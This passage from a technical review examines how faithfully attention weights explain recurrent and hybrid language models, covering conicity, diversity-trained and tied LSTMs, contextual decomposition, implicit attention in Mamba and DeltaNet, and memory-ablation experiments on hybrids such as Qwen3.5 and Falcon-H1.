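| 4 | none | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because this model is linear, each total also gives the effect of deleting that word's input. For example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by $1.22x_1$. The fourth word contributes 1.00 even though it has no square in the heatmap.

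The result depends on how much the recurrent state keeps at each step. If it kept only 50 percent, the contributions through attention would be 0.375, 0.55 and 0.70, and if it kept nothing, they would equal the weights. A memory of word embeddings, like that of Tran and colleagues, removes the route through later stored states even when the recurrent state keeps 80 percent. The totals for the first three words would then be 0.61, 0.84 and 1.50. These are closer to the weights, but the ratio of the first to the third is still far from one to seven.

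In a real network the routes can also oppose each other. If the output were $z_4 - h_4$, the first three words would contribute 0.20, 0.12 and −0.10. The third word would then have the smallest influence of the four, despite its weight of 0.7.

Serrano and Smith found a similar dependence on mixing in their text classifiers. Some of these had convolutional layers, which mix a word only with its two neighbors on either side. When Serrano and Smith removed the largest weights first, the convolutional classifiers changed their decisions much sooner than the recurrent ones. They inferred that a recurrent layer spreads the signal of a few informative words over many positions. The difference was much smaller in the hierarchical models, perhaps because these apply attention to only a handful of sentences, so a sentence and its neighbors make up much of the text.

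### When the stored states are alike

Two sets of weights, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, produce context vectors that differ by

$$z - z' = \sum_i (\alpha_i - \alpha'_i)\,h_i = \sum_i (\alpha_i - \alpha'_i)(h_i - \bar{h})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average stored state. Both sets sum to 1, so anything that all the stored states have in common cancels. With stored states of (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1), weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give (10, −0.6). Reversing them gives (10, 0.6), which is nearly the same vector. When states are this similar, the route through the weights themselves nearly closes as well, because $h_i - z_t$ is small.

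The context vectors can even be identical. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text is more than one token longer than the number of entries in a head's value vectors, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give exactly the same output. In BERT, the model they studied, these vectors have 64 entries. An LSTM that stores vectors of 300 numbers would need more than 301 of them for the same guarantee, so near-duplicate vectors are the more likely problem.

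Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, but the resulting weights can be negative. Naim and Asher's alternative projection can also produce negative weights, although they say it always yields a proper probability distribution. For example, if three stored values of 1, 0 and −1 have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection preserves the context value of 0.97 and the sum of 1, but the new weights are 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Neither method addresses the mixing of words inside each stored state.

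Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike the states of trained LSTM classifiers are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(h_i, \bar{h})$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point the same way. Mohankumar and colleagues, who used mostly the same tasks as Jain and Wallace, found values from 0.43 to 0.77. Vectors with random directions had values from 0.02 to 0.30, depending largely on the length of the text, since $m$ perpendicular vectors of equal length have a conicity of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Mohankumar and colleagues describe the LSTM states as lying in a narrow cone. Cosines of 0.77 and 0.43 correspond to angles of about 40 and 65 degrees, so the cone isn't very narrow, but the states are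 clearly far from independent.

They argue that this similarity is one reason why shuffling the weights of such classifiers often changes so little. They are probably right, but conicity alone can't establish it. Adding one fixed vector to every stored state would push conicity toward 1, but it would only add a constant to the context vector. A bias in the output layer could cancel that constant, and the predictions would then depend on the weights exactly as before. The effect of shuffling depends on how the output layer responds to the remaining differences between the states, which conicity doesn't measure.

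In these classifiers, punctuation made up 11 percent of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6 percent of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the states may summarize the whole context. If so, a large weight on a full stop may give the classifier information about the words before it, even though their own weights are small.

### Keeping the states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to make the states less alike. Their orthogonal LSTM computes a provisional state $\hat{h}_t$ as usual, then subtracts the part that points along the sum of all earlier states:

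$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t^{\top}s_t}{s_t^{\top}s_t}\,s_t, \qquad s_t = \sum_{i<t}h_i$$

(*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, calls this the Gram–Schmidt process. That process would make each state perpendicular to every earlier one, which is impossible for a text of 2,000 words and states of 256 numbers.)

The diversity LSTM uses the ordinary LSTM equations but adds conicity, usually multiplied by 0.5, to the training loss as a penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, with conicity in brackets. The last column gives results for a classifier with attention but no recurrence.

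| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity | Orthogonal | No recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 81.79 (0.68) | 79.95 (0.20) | 80.05 (0.28) | 80.05 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.60 (0.53) | 95.40 (0.06) | 96.00 (0.18) | 92.85 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 92.31 (0.61) | 91.99 (0.08) | 87.05 (0.12) | 85.39 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78.23 (0.56) | 76.96 (0.12) | 76.46 (0.27) | 75.35 |
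| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 40.10 (0.48) | 40.20 (0.05) | 56.10 (0.21) | 33.20 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.07 (0.45) | 58.19 (0.06) | 54.30 (0.07) | 37.40 |

Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially, and removing weights from largest to smallest changed decisions much sooner than in the ordinary LSTM. The removal test had two exceptions. In paraphrase detection, decisions still changed late, which makes sense if the model has to compare whole sentences. In question answering, decisions already changed early in the ordinary LSTM because its weights fell on the answer words.

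The new models were almost certain to do better on those two tests, because the weights have to matter more once the states differ. Other results are more persuasive. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate program to find a small set of words from which each classifier could still predict nearly as well. In long film reviews, these words received 47 percent of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 76 percent in the diversity LSTM. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on sentence pairs. Attention to punctuation on Yelp dropped to 3.1 percent.

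Some of the diversity LSTM's conicity values are lower than random vectors would give, for example 0.06 on Yelp against 0.14. Values this low mean that the states partly cancel when averaged, which they can do without being diverse. If 51 of 100 states of equal length pointed one way and 49 the opposite way, conicity would be only 0.02, although all of them would lie on one line. The penalty may therefore have sorted the states into opposing groups, such as evidence for and against a label. That arrangement might be easy to interpret in a two-way classifier, but the states would not be diverse in the usual sense.

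Tutek and Šnajder tried instead to keep each hidden state close to its own word. Their simplest methods append the word's embedding $e_t$ to the hidden state or add it in. A third method, tying, penalizes the distance between the two during training:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A fourth method also trains the LSTM to predict randomly hidden words from the states at their positions. The table gives F1 scores in percent and, in brackets, the change after shuffling the weights.

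| Task | Ordinary | Embedding appended | Tying | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| News articles | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| Baseball or hockey | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
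| Anemia in hospital records | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Tying lowered performance by at most 1.2 points and made the classifiers far more sensitive to their attention weights. Appending the embedding made little difference on four of the five tasks.

Tutek and Šnajder also estimated the mutual information between states and words, which measures how much information a state contains about the word at its position. On short film reviews it was 2.3 for the ordinary model, 4.9 with tying and 5.1 when they added the embedding to the state. So adding the embedding preserved the word at least as well as tying did. But it barely changed the probability predicted from a single average position, which went from 0.71 to 0.69, while tying lowered it to 0.59. A state can contain information about its own word and still contain information about the others. A weight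 can refer to one word only if the state leaves out the other words, and only tying encourages the state to do so.

Tying may work less well in deeper models. On long film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, so the weights mattered less as layers were added. With tying, the drops were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. Tutek and Šnajder treat these results as preliminary, and the pattern was irregular on other tasks.

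### A more readable model may be a different model

Two models can reach the same label from different words, so a heatmap from a retrained classifier explains only that classifier. If a hospital already uses the ordinary LSTM, the tidier weights of its diversity-trained counterpart don't show which words the ordinary one relied on, even where the two agree on the diagnosis.

The accuracy figures suggest that retraining sometimes changes the model considerably. On short film reviews, neither of Mohankumar and colleagues' modified LSTMs did better than the classifier without recurrence. On diabetes records, the ordinary LSTM beat that classifier by 6.9 points, but the orthogonal LSTM beat it by only 1.7. In these cases, the weights may have become easier to interpret because the model had largely stopped using context. But on Yelp, the diversity LSTM kept nearly all of the ordinary LSTM's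 advantage over the classifier.

Tutek and Šnajder consider it a good sign when a model's predictions are sensitive to its attention weights, because this leaves fewer alternative explanations. I only partly agree. If a classifier finds five strongly negative phrases in a review, moving weight from one to another should be unlikely to change its prediction. Training it to depend on a single phrase would make it more fragile without making its weights a more faithful explanation of its predictions. Tutek and Šnajder also warn that their method isn't foolproof and that most of the datasets lack human annotations of the relevant words.

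Changing the model can also move the explanation somewhere other than the weights. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each term of the context vector by a learned score $s$ that depends only on the word:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}\, h_i$$

They then deleted the top-ranked word from each text. When words were ranked by weight times gradient, the deletion changed 11.7 percent of decisions before the modification and 14.0 percent after the simplest version of it, averaged over several kinds of classifier with the tanh form of attention. Ranking by weight alone became less effective, with the figure falling from 8.4 to 7.3 percent. We should expect this, because a word's share of the sum now depends on $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$, and a heatmap of $\alpha_i$ leaves out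 $s_{x_i}$.

The objection no longer applies if people use the readable model to make the actual decisions. The model then only has to be accurate enough, and for tying it often would be.

### Whether next-word training already does this

Tutek and Šnajder blame the mixing on the lack of a word-level objective. A classifier learns from one label per text, so nothing in its training encourages the state at "actor" to retain information about that word. A language model predicts a word at every position, but this does not necessarily solve the problem.

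In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same transformer architecture on three tasks and estimated how much information the vectors in each layer contained about the word at their position. In the left-to-right language model, this information declined from layer to layer, while information about the following word grew. In the model trained to fill in hidden words, information about the word at each position declined and then recovered in the top two layers. In the translation model, it declined only slightly.

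So next-word training rewards a state for predicting the next word, while a heatmap labels that state with the current word. If LSTMs behave similarly, the state stored at "all" partly predicts "the", and a later weight on "all" may retrieve that prediction. One LSTM result that Voita and colleagues cite is consistent with this. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) found that words could be identified more accurately from the states of untrained LSTMs than from those of trained ones. It also found that even untrained LSTMs mix in neighboring words, with relatively more distant ones in the upper layers, so some of the mixing comes from the architecture.

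The evidence from language models on the similarity of states is more encouraging. ELMo is a pair of two-layer LSTM language models, one for each reading direction. *Lost in Context?* (2022) found an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 between random words in ELMo's last layer, whereas GPT-2's vectors lie close together in a narrow cone. The paper suggests that next-word training causes this closeness, but ELMo's LSTMs were trained that way too.

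However, attention weights are distributed over words in the same sentence, whose states are more alike. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) applied the conicity formula to individual sentences and subtracted the average cosine between random words. The result was higher in ELMo than in BERT or GPT-2, and it rose in ELMo's upper layer. It is partly due to sentences being short, since even ten perpendicular vectors would score 0.32, but sentence length can't explain the rise between layers. ELMo's states also combine both reading directions, so a model that reads only forward may differ.

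Training a language model with an attention layer favors storing words distinctly to some extent, because later predictions use the stored states. But each stored state also has to predict the next word and carry the history forward, and a penalty tying the whole state to its word would interfere with both. The key-value-predict model of Daniluk and colleagues could avoid this, because the penalty could apply to only the value part. The direct path would remain, and in the worked example it gives the first word an influence of 0.51, five times its attention weight.

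## Can the recurrent state's own use of history be measured?

In the worked example, the direct path gave the first word a weight of 0.51 because three updates each kept 80 percent of it. Weights of the same kind can be computed from an LSTM's gates without retraining it. They cover a part of the model that the attention heatmap leaves out, but they are not full explanations either, because each gate's value also depends on earlier words.

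### Weights made of gates

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, substituted the LSTM's cell update into itself until the memory cell became a sum over words:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k\Big)\odot i_j\odot \tilde{c}_j$$

The new content $\tilde{c}_j$ from word $j$ is multiplied by the input gate at that word and by every later forget gate. (Salton and Kelleher's explanation of their averaging model rests on these products, which they did not compute.)

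Suppose one unit of the cell has processed three words. Its forget gate was 0.9 at the second word and 0.5 at the third.

| Word | Input gate | Later forget gates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.6 | none | 0.60 |

The first word has more than three times the weight of the second because the input gate let in so little of the second. If the two forget gates swapped values, the first word's weight would stay at 0.36 and the second's would rise to 0.18. The weights add up to 1.06 here, but the total isn't fixed. Each unit has its own set of weights, so a layer with 650 units has 650 weights for each earlier word.

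Murdoch and Szlam scored each word by adding the terms of the sum in order and recording how much each term changed the output. They looked for phrases with consistently high scores and built a crude classifier that searches a text for these phrases and returns the label of the first match. For comparison, they built similar classifiers using scores from the gradient and from the change in the cell at each word. The cell-change score ignores later forget gates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

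| Classifier | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews (SST) | Questions about films |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from gate products | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from changes in the cell | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Including the later forget gates helped on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words, but not on the single sentences of SST, probably because a long review has many more gates between a word and the end. The test is indirect, since a phrase can be a good clue to the label even if the LSTM didn't rely on it.

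The sum for $c_t$ is exact, but its terms don't belong to single words, because both $i_j$ and $\tilde{c}_j$ depend on the previous hidden state. In "not good", the content that enters the cell at "good" may be negative because of "not", yet all of it is attributed to "good" in the formula. When a later word closes a forget gate, it erases content from the cell, but this appears in the formula only as smaller weights on the erased words. Context also made some of the extracted phrases unreliable. "Gets the job done" counts as positive, but one negative review uses it to describe "a sleepy afternoon rental".

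### Splitting the state between a phrase and the rest

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, addressed this problem with a method called contextual decomposition. One first chooses a word or phrase, such as "not bad". The trained LSTM then processes the text as usual, while the method splits every state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

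The $\beta$ part comes from the phrase alone. The $\gamma$ part holds everything else, including joint effects of the phrase and other words. Both start at zero, and each step updates them as follows:

1. The input to a gate is a sum of up to four things: the current word, the $\beta$ part of the previous state, its $\gamma$ part, and a bias (a learned constant). The method divides the gate's value among them.
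2. The products $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$ then expand into many smaller products.
3. A small product goes to $\beta^c_t$ if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias. All others go to $\gamma^c_t$.
4. The method divides $\tanh(c_t)$ in the same way and multiplies both parts by the output gate, which gives $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$.

At a word inside the phrase, for example, the old cell content splits into

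$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t\odot c_{t-1} ={}& \big[L(W_f x_t)+L(U_f\beta_{t-1})+L(b_f)\big]\odot\beta^c_{t-1} && \text{phrase}\\
&+ L(U_f\gamma_{t-1})\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + f_t\odot\gamma^c_{t-1} && \text{everything else}
\end{aligned}
$$

After the last word, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the output matrix gives the phrase's score.

The function $L$ gives an input's share of the gate value. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so how much an input adds depends on the order in which the inputs are added. For example, if the inputs to tanh are 2 and 1, adding the 2 first raises the result from 0 to 0.964, but adding it second raises the result only from 0.762 to 0.995. The method gives the 2 the average of these increases, 0.599. The 1 gets 0.396, and the two shares add up to tanh(3). This average over orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

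Phrase scores can now reflect negation, because a product of "not" in the old state and "bad" in the current gate counts toward "not bad" but not toward "bad" alone. Murdoch and colleagues isolate this interaction by subtracting the words' scores from the phrase's score. If "not" scored −0.5, "bad" −2 and "not bad" +1, the interaction would be 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) = 3.5. A row of attention weights cannot express this because it has only one number per position. In an LSTM trained on SST, the interactions for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting", but the two groups overlapped when scores were computed by blanking out words.

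They also collected reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole, and tested whether each method could tell positive passages from negative ones. On a scale of separation from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the gradient 0.61 and blanking out words 0.58. The gate products of Murdoch and Szlam scored 0 and tended to rate negative passages as more positive than positive ones.

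A high score in this test doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful explanation. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition marks "my favorite" as positive, while the other methods rate "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues count that against the other methods. But "favorite" may well make this phrase more negative, since a place that used to be a favorite has gotten worse. Blanking out the word tests whether it has that effect, while contextual decomposition estimates what the phrase contributes apart from its surroundings. That estimate is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the words' contributions interact nonlinearly, so separating them can't give the exact impact of any one word.

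### A default that belongs to no word

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, applied the method to a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. They asked what determines the model's choice of verb form in sentences like "The boys near the car greet".

Jumelet and colleagues first had to change how the method assigns credit for products of gate and content. The plural comes from "boys", but the words in between help determine when the gates release it. The original method would credit such a product to everything other than the subject. Jumelet and colleagues credit it to the subject if the content comes from the subject and other words affect only the gate.

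They then had the model choose between "greet" and "greets" using only one part of its output. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Subject, other noun | Full model | Subject's part | Subject's part without gate biases | Gate biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 72.7 | 99.8 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
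| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 99.8 | 7.0 |

The gate biases almost always favor a singular verb, so the model predicts a singular by default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural. Frequency doesn't explain this default, since the plural forms of these verbs were more than five times as common in the training text. For pronouns, the same LSTM defaulted to "he", which was the more frequent form.

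An attention heatmap could not show this kind of reliance, because it would have a full row of weights over words even for a verb form that came mostly from the biases.

The exact figures depend on where the bias is placed when averaging over orders. Murdoch and colleagues had always put it first, which gives it a larger share. Under that rule, the subject's part without gate biases was right for only 14.3 percent of the sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun, instead of 60.5 percent. Jumelet and colleagues discovered this after peer review. The singular default appeared under both rules, but a single percentage from this method is weak evidence.

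### Adding an attention head

Kersten, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, extended the method to Merity's single-headed attention network and compared it with a plain LSTM, in English and Dutch. Attention lowered perplexity by about 5 percent in both languages. For each sentence, they checked whether the subject contributed more to the correct verb form than to the wrong one. These are some of the English results, in percent:

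| Sentence | Attention: verb correct | Attention: subject favors correct form | LSTM: verb correct | LSTM: subject favors correct form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| The boys greet | 99.3 | 11.7 | 96.3 | 35.7 |
| The boys at the car greet | 82.5 | 8.8 | 93.3 | 54.6 |

"The boy" and "The boys" differ only in the noun, so a model that usually gets both verbs right must be using the noun's number. The second row seems to contradict this, but the measure could still give that result if both nouns favored "greets", "boys" less strongly, and the biases outweighed that preference only for "boys". Comparing "boy" with "boys" for the same verb form would have been a better test.

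The extension itself may also be at fault. Attention layers need two operations that the original method did not cover, softmax and layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard spread. Kersten and colleagues apply each to the phrase's part alone:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta), \qquad \beta' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta) - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the normalization's bias. Halving $\beta$ leaves $\mathrm{LN}(\beta)$ unchanged, so a faint contribution comes out as large as a strong one. With softmax, the phrase's weights always sum to 1 and everything else gets a total of 0. A phrase that added nothing to the scores would still receive even weights. Kersten and colleagues leave the cause of the odd results open and suggest checking them against other methods. Until someone does, they are poor evidence that attention changed how the model uses subjects.

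### Token-to-token weights in Mamba

In an LSTM, the gates depend on the previous hidden state, so the gate products can't separate one word from another. Many newer recurrent layers compute their gates from the layer's input at the current position. Mamba, introduced in 2023, is the best known. For one channel, meaning one entry of the token vectors, its core is

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

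$\bar{A}_t$ acts as a forget gate, $\bar{B}_t$ controls what enters the state and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this update into a matrix of weights:

$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t}\tilde{\alpha}_{t,j}\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{t,j} = C_t\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}\bar{A}_k\Big)\bar{B}_j$$

This is the LSTM formula with a query added. $C_t$ corresponds to the query and $\bar{B}_j$ to the key, with the decay between them. If the gates of the three-word example were Mamba's and $C_3$ were −2, the weights would be −0.72, −0.20 and −1.20. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) sums up the main difference from softmax attention, which is that Mamba has decay in place of a fixed total.

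Implicit weights therefore avoid some faults of explicit ones. They can be negative, which shows that a token pushes a channel down. They can all be near zero when no information from the past is needed. They also describe the recurrence itself, the direct path that an attention heatmap doesn't show.

These matrices are much harder to display than a transformer's. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, so it has at least 49,000 matrices, compared with 144 for the smallest GPT-2. Ali and colleagues average over channels when they build explanations, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. Their plots show absolute values, which hides the signs.

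A token can still have more influence than its weight. Ali and colleagues describe a channel that counts consecutive ones by using the current input as its forget gate:

$$h_t = x_t h_{t-1} + x_t$$

After the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1, the state is 4 and every input has a weight of 1. Changing the third input to 0 resets the count, so the state ends at 1. The third input's influence is therefore 3, three times its weight, because it also controls the weights of the inputs before it. In explicit attention, too, an input can influence the result by changing the weights.

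### Removal tests

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. A short convolution first mixes each token with a few before it, and a gate later scales the output. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, multiplied these parts into one matrix:

$$H = G\,\tilde{\alpha}\,Z\,M$$

Here $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ the activation function and $G$ the gate. The same researchers derived similar matrices for other recurrent layers, including RWKV and Griffin.

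Both papers tested the matrices on image classifiers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They removed pixels from the highest-ranked down, much as Serrano and Smith removed attention weights, and then from the lowest-ranked up. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the removal steps, with pixels ranked by the weights alone.

| Weights | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
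|---|---|---|
| Mamba, recurrence only | 17.3 | 34.0 |
| Mamba, all parts of the layer | 13.3 | 47.7 |
| Transformer attention | 20.7 | 40.8 |

The two Mamba rows describe the same classifier, so the improvement is evidence for the fuller matrix. The transformer is a different model, and Ali and colleagues warn that such scores don't show which model is easier to explain. They suspect Mamba is simply more sensitive to blacked-out patches. The table also doesn't include a random ranking for comparison.

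The gains were smaller on text. Zimerman and colleagues combined the matrices with gradients and tested language models of 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on science questions. The fuller matrix improved the score by 10 to 13 percent when they removed the least relevant words first, and by about 2 percent when they started with an empty text and restored the most relevant words first.

### From weights to contributions

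Implicit weights, like explicit ones, don't show the size of the vectors they multiply. To account for this, Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, compute the whole vector that each token adds to a layer's output and use its length as the score. They tested the method on tasks where the relevant earlier tokens are known.

In one task, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens. A good heatmap should show a bright diagonal linking each copied token to its original. For Mamba-2, a later version of the layer, the weights of Ali and colleagues scored 0.79 and contribution lengths scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the original Mamba, the scores were closer, at 0.84 and 0.88 respectively.

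In German–English translation, the error rate against handmade alignments fell from about 0.85 to between 0.44 and 0.52. Those figures come from the best layer for each method. When Pitorro and Treviso combined all layers into one map, the error was 0.63 to 0.69, so someone who didn't know which layer to pick would do much worse.

The contributions are not quite exact, because the activation function after the convolution doesn't split into a sum. When Pitorro and Treviso retrained a model without that function, the approximation error dropped to zero and translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4). As with the diversity LSTM, though, the exact decomposition explains the retrained model and not the original.

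In one example, a Mamba-2 model had to find the number attached to one of several keys in a long text, but it returned the wrong number. The contribution map showed that the model did not focus consistently on the right key. The older weights did not show this and often highlighted misleading tokens.

Other work has examined whether implicit weights form the patterns known from transformers. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) analyses a simplified Mamba that recalls what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, much as the cache of Grave and colleagues does. In the ideal solution, all the weight falls on the tokens that came right after those earlier occurrences, and the trained model's weights came close to that. This is good evidence that implicit weights can be selective, but the model was built around one task.

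*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapts a test for attention sinks to the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B. A channel counts as having a sink if the first token's weight, averaged over all positions including the first, exceeds 0.3. This threshold is hard to interpret here because implicit weights have no fixed total, so 0.3 may be large in one channel and small in another. The texts were also only 16 tokens long, and at that length even a softmax head that weighted all available tokens equally would average 0.21 on the first token.

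### Memories that overwrite

Some recent layers don't just let old content fade. Gated DeltaNet stores associations between keys and values in a matrix $S_t$. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it, the layer first decays the memory, then looks up what it already holds under the new key and writes only the difference:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + b_t\,(v_t - a_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

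The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ control how much the layer keeps and writes. If the layer reads out $S_t q_t$, unrolling gives token $j$ the weight

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{t,j} = b_j\,k_j^{\top}\Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} a_m\,(I - b_m k_m k_m^{\top})\Big)q_t$$

with the factors in the order of the tokens. Suppose a later token has the same key as token $j$, of length 1, and $b_m$ is 1. Then $k_j^{\top}(I - k_m k_m^{\top})$ is zero, and so is the weight on token $j$ from then on. A matrix of weights would correctly show that the old value is gone, but nothing in it would mark the token that erased it.

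*DeltaTrace* (2026) covers this case by passing signed contributions backward through each memory update to the values, keys and both gates, and from there to the input tokens. The token that caused the erasure can then get its own score. The method compares the text with a reference input, so the scores depend on that reference and measure a difference between the two inputs.

Following the contributions down to the input also deals with a labelling problem that arises when a single layer's weights are read alone. In the first layer, apart from the effect of the convolution, $x_j$ is the token at position $j$. In higher layers, $x_j$ also contains information from earlier tokens, as an LSTM's stored states do, and in a hybrid model it contains whatever the attention layers below have retrieved.

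## What do attention weights miss in current hybrid models?

Most layers of a typical hybrid model have no attention weights. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, 24 of the 32 layers are recurrent. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the attention layers look up particular facts in the text. The recurrent layers largely determine the language and manner of the reply, and help select which fact the attention layers look up. An attention heatmap can therefore show where a hybrid found a fact, but it leaves out much of the earlier text's effect on the answer.

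### How the layers fit together

Hybrids exist mainly to save computation. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token in an attention cache, which grows with the text. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size. Designers therefore use many recurrent layers and add enough attention to recover exact details, which a fixed-size state tends to lose.

Sequential hybrids stack recurrent and attention layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports three recurrent layers to each attention layer in Qwen3.5, two in Google's RecurrentGemma and nine in IBM's Granite-4.0-H. Jamba's ratio is close to Granite's. The version that Michalak and Abreu (2025) studied in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* has one attention layer in every eight.

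Falcon-H1 has both kinds in every block, a design that Zuo, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *Falcon-H1*, call a parallel hybrid. Attention and a Mamba layer process the same input. According to *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, the developer's post about an Arabic version, the block then joins the two outputs end to end and applies one output matrix. This is the same as transforming the outputs separately and adding them:

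$$W\,[a_t;\, s_t] = W_a a_t + W_s s_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the output of attention and $s_t$ is the output of the Mamba layer. The sum has the same form as in an LSTM with attention, where the second term was the direct path. A heatmap shows the weights used to compute $a_t$ but nothing about $s_t$.

The two kinds of layer are harder to separate in a sequential hybrid because each works on the other's output. In Qwen3.5, three recurrent layers come before the first attention layer, so the word labels on its attention heatmaps are as imprecise as those for an LSTM that stores hidden states.

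The arrangement also affects what the layers learn. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 models on the same data with the same settings. The attention and Mamba layers produced similar output vectors in sequential hybrids but much less similar ones in parallel hybrids, especially in the early and middle layers. Sequential hybrids recalled more from short texts, and parallel hybrids recalled more from long ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that parallel hybrids do better on long texts because their layers keep different information, but they did not test this by making the outputs more alike.

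### Keeping one memory and emptying the other

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separately tested the two memories of trained hybrids, the attention cache and the recurrent states. They had a model process a context, such as a small dictionary or the instruction to answer only in French, and saved both memories. Then they emptied one and let the model continue with a question. All the layers still processed the question normally, so the experiment removed only what that memory carried over from the context.

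They used four tasks. Two required exact recall, one of the value stored under a key and the other of the item at a given position in a list. In the third, the model had to answer an English question in the language the context requested. In the fourth, the context described a persona, such as a pirate or a wizard, and another language model judged whether the reply fit the persona. The table gives success rates in percent.

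| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under a key | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Item in a list | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

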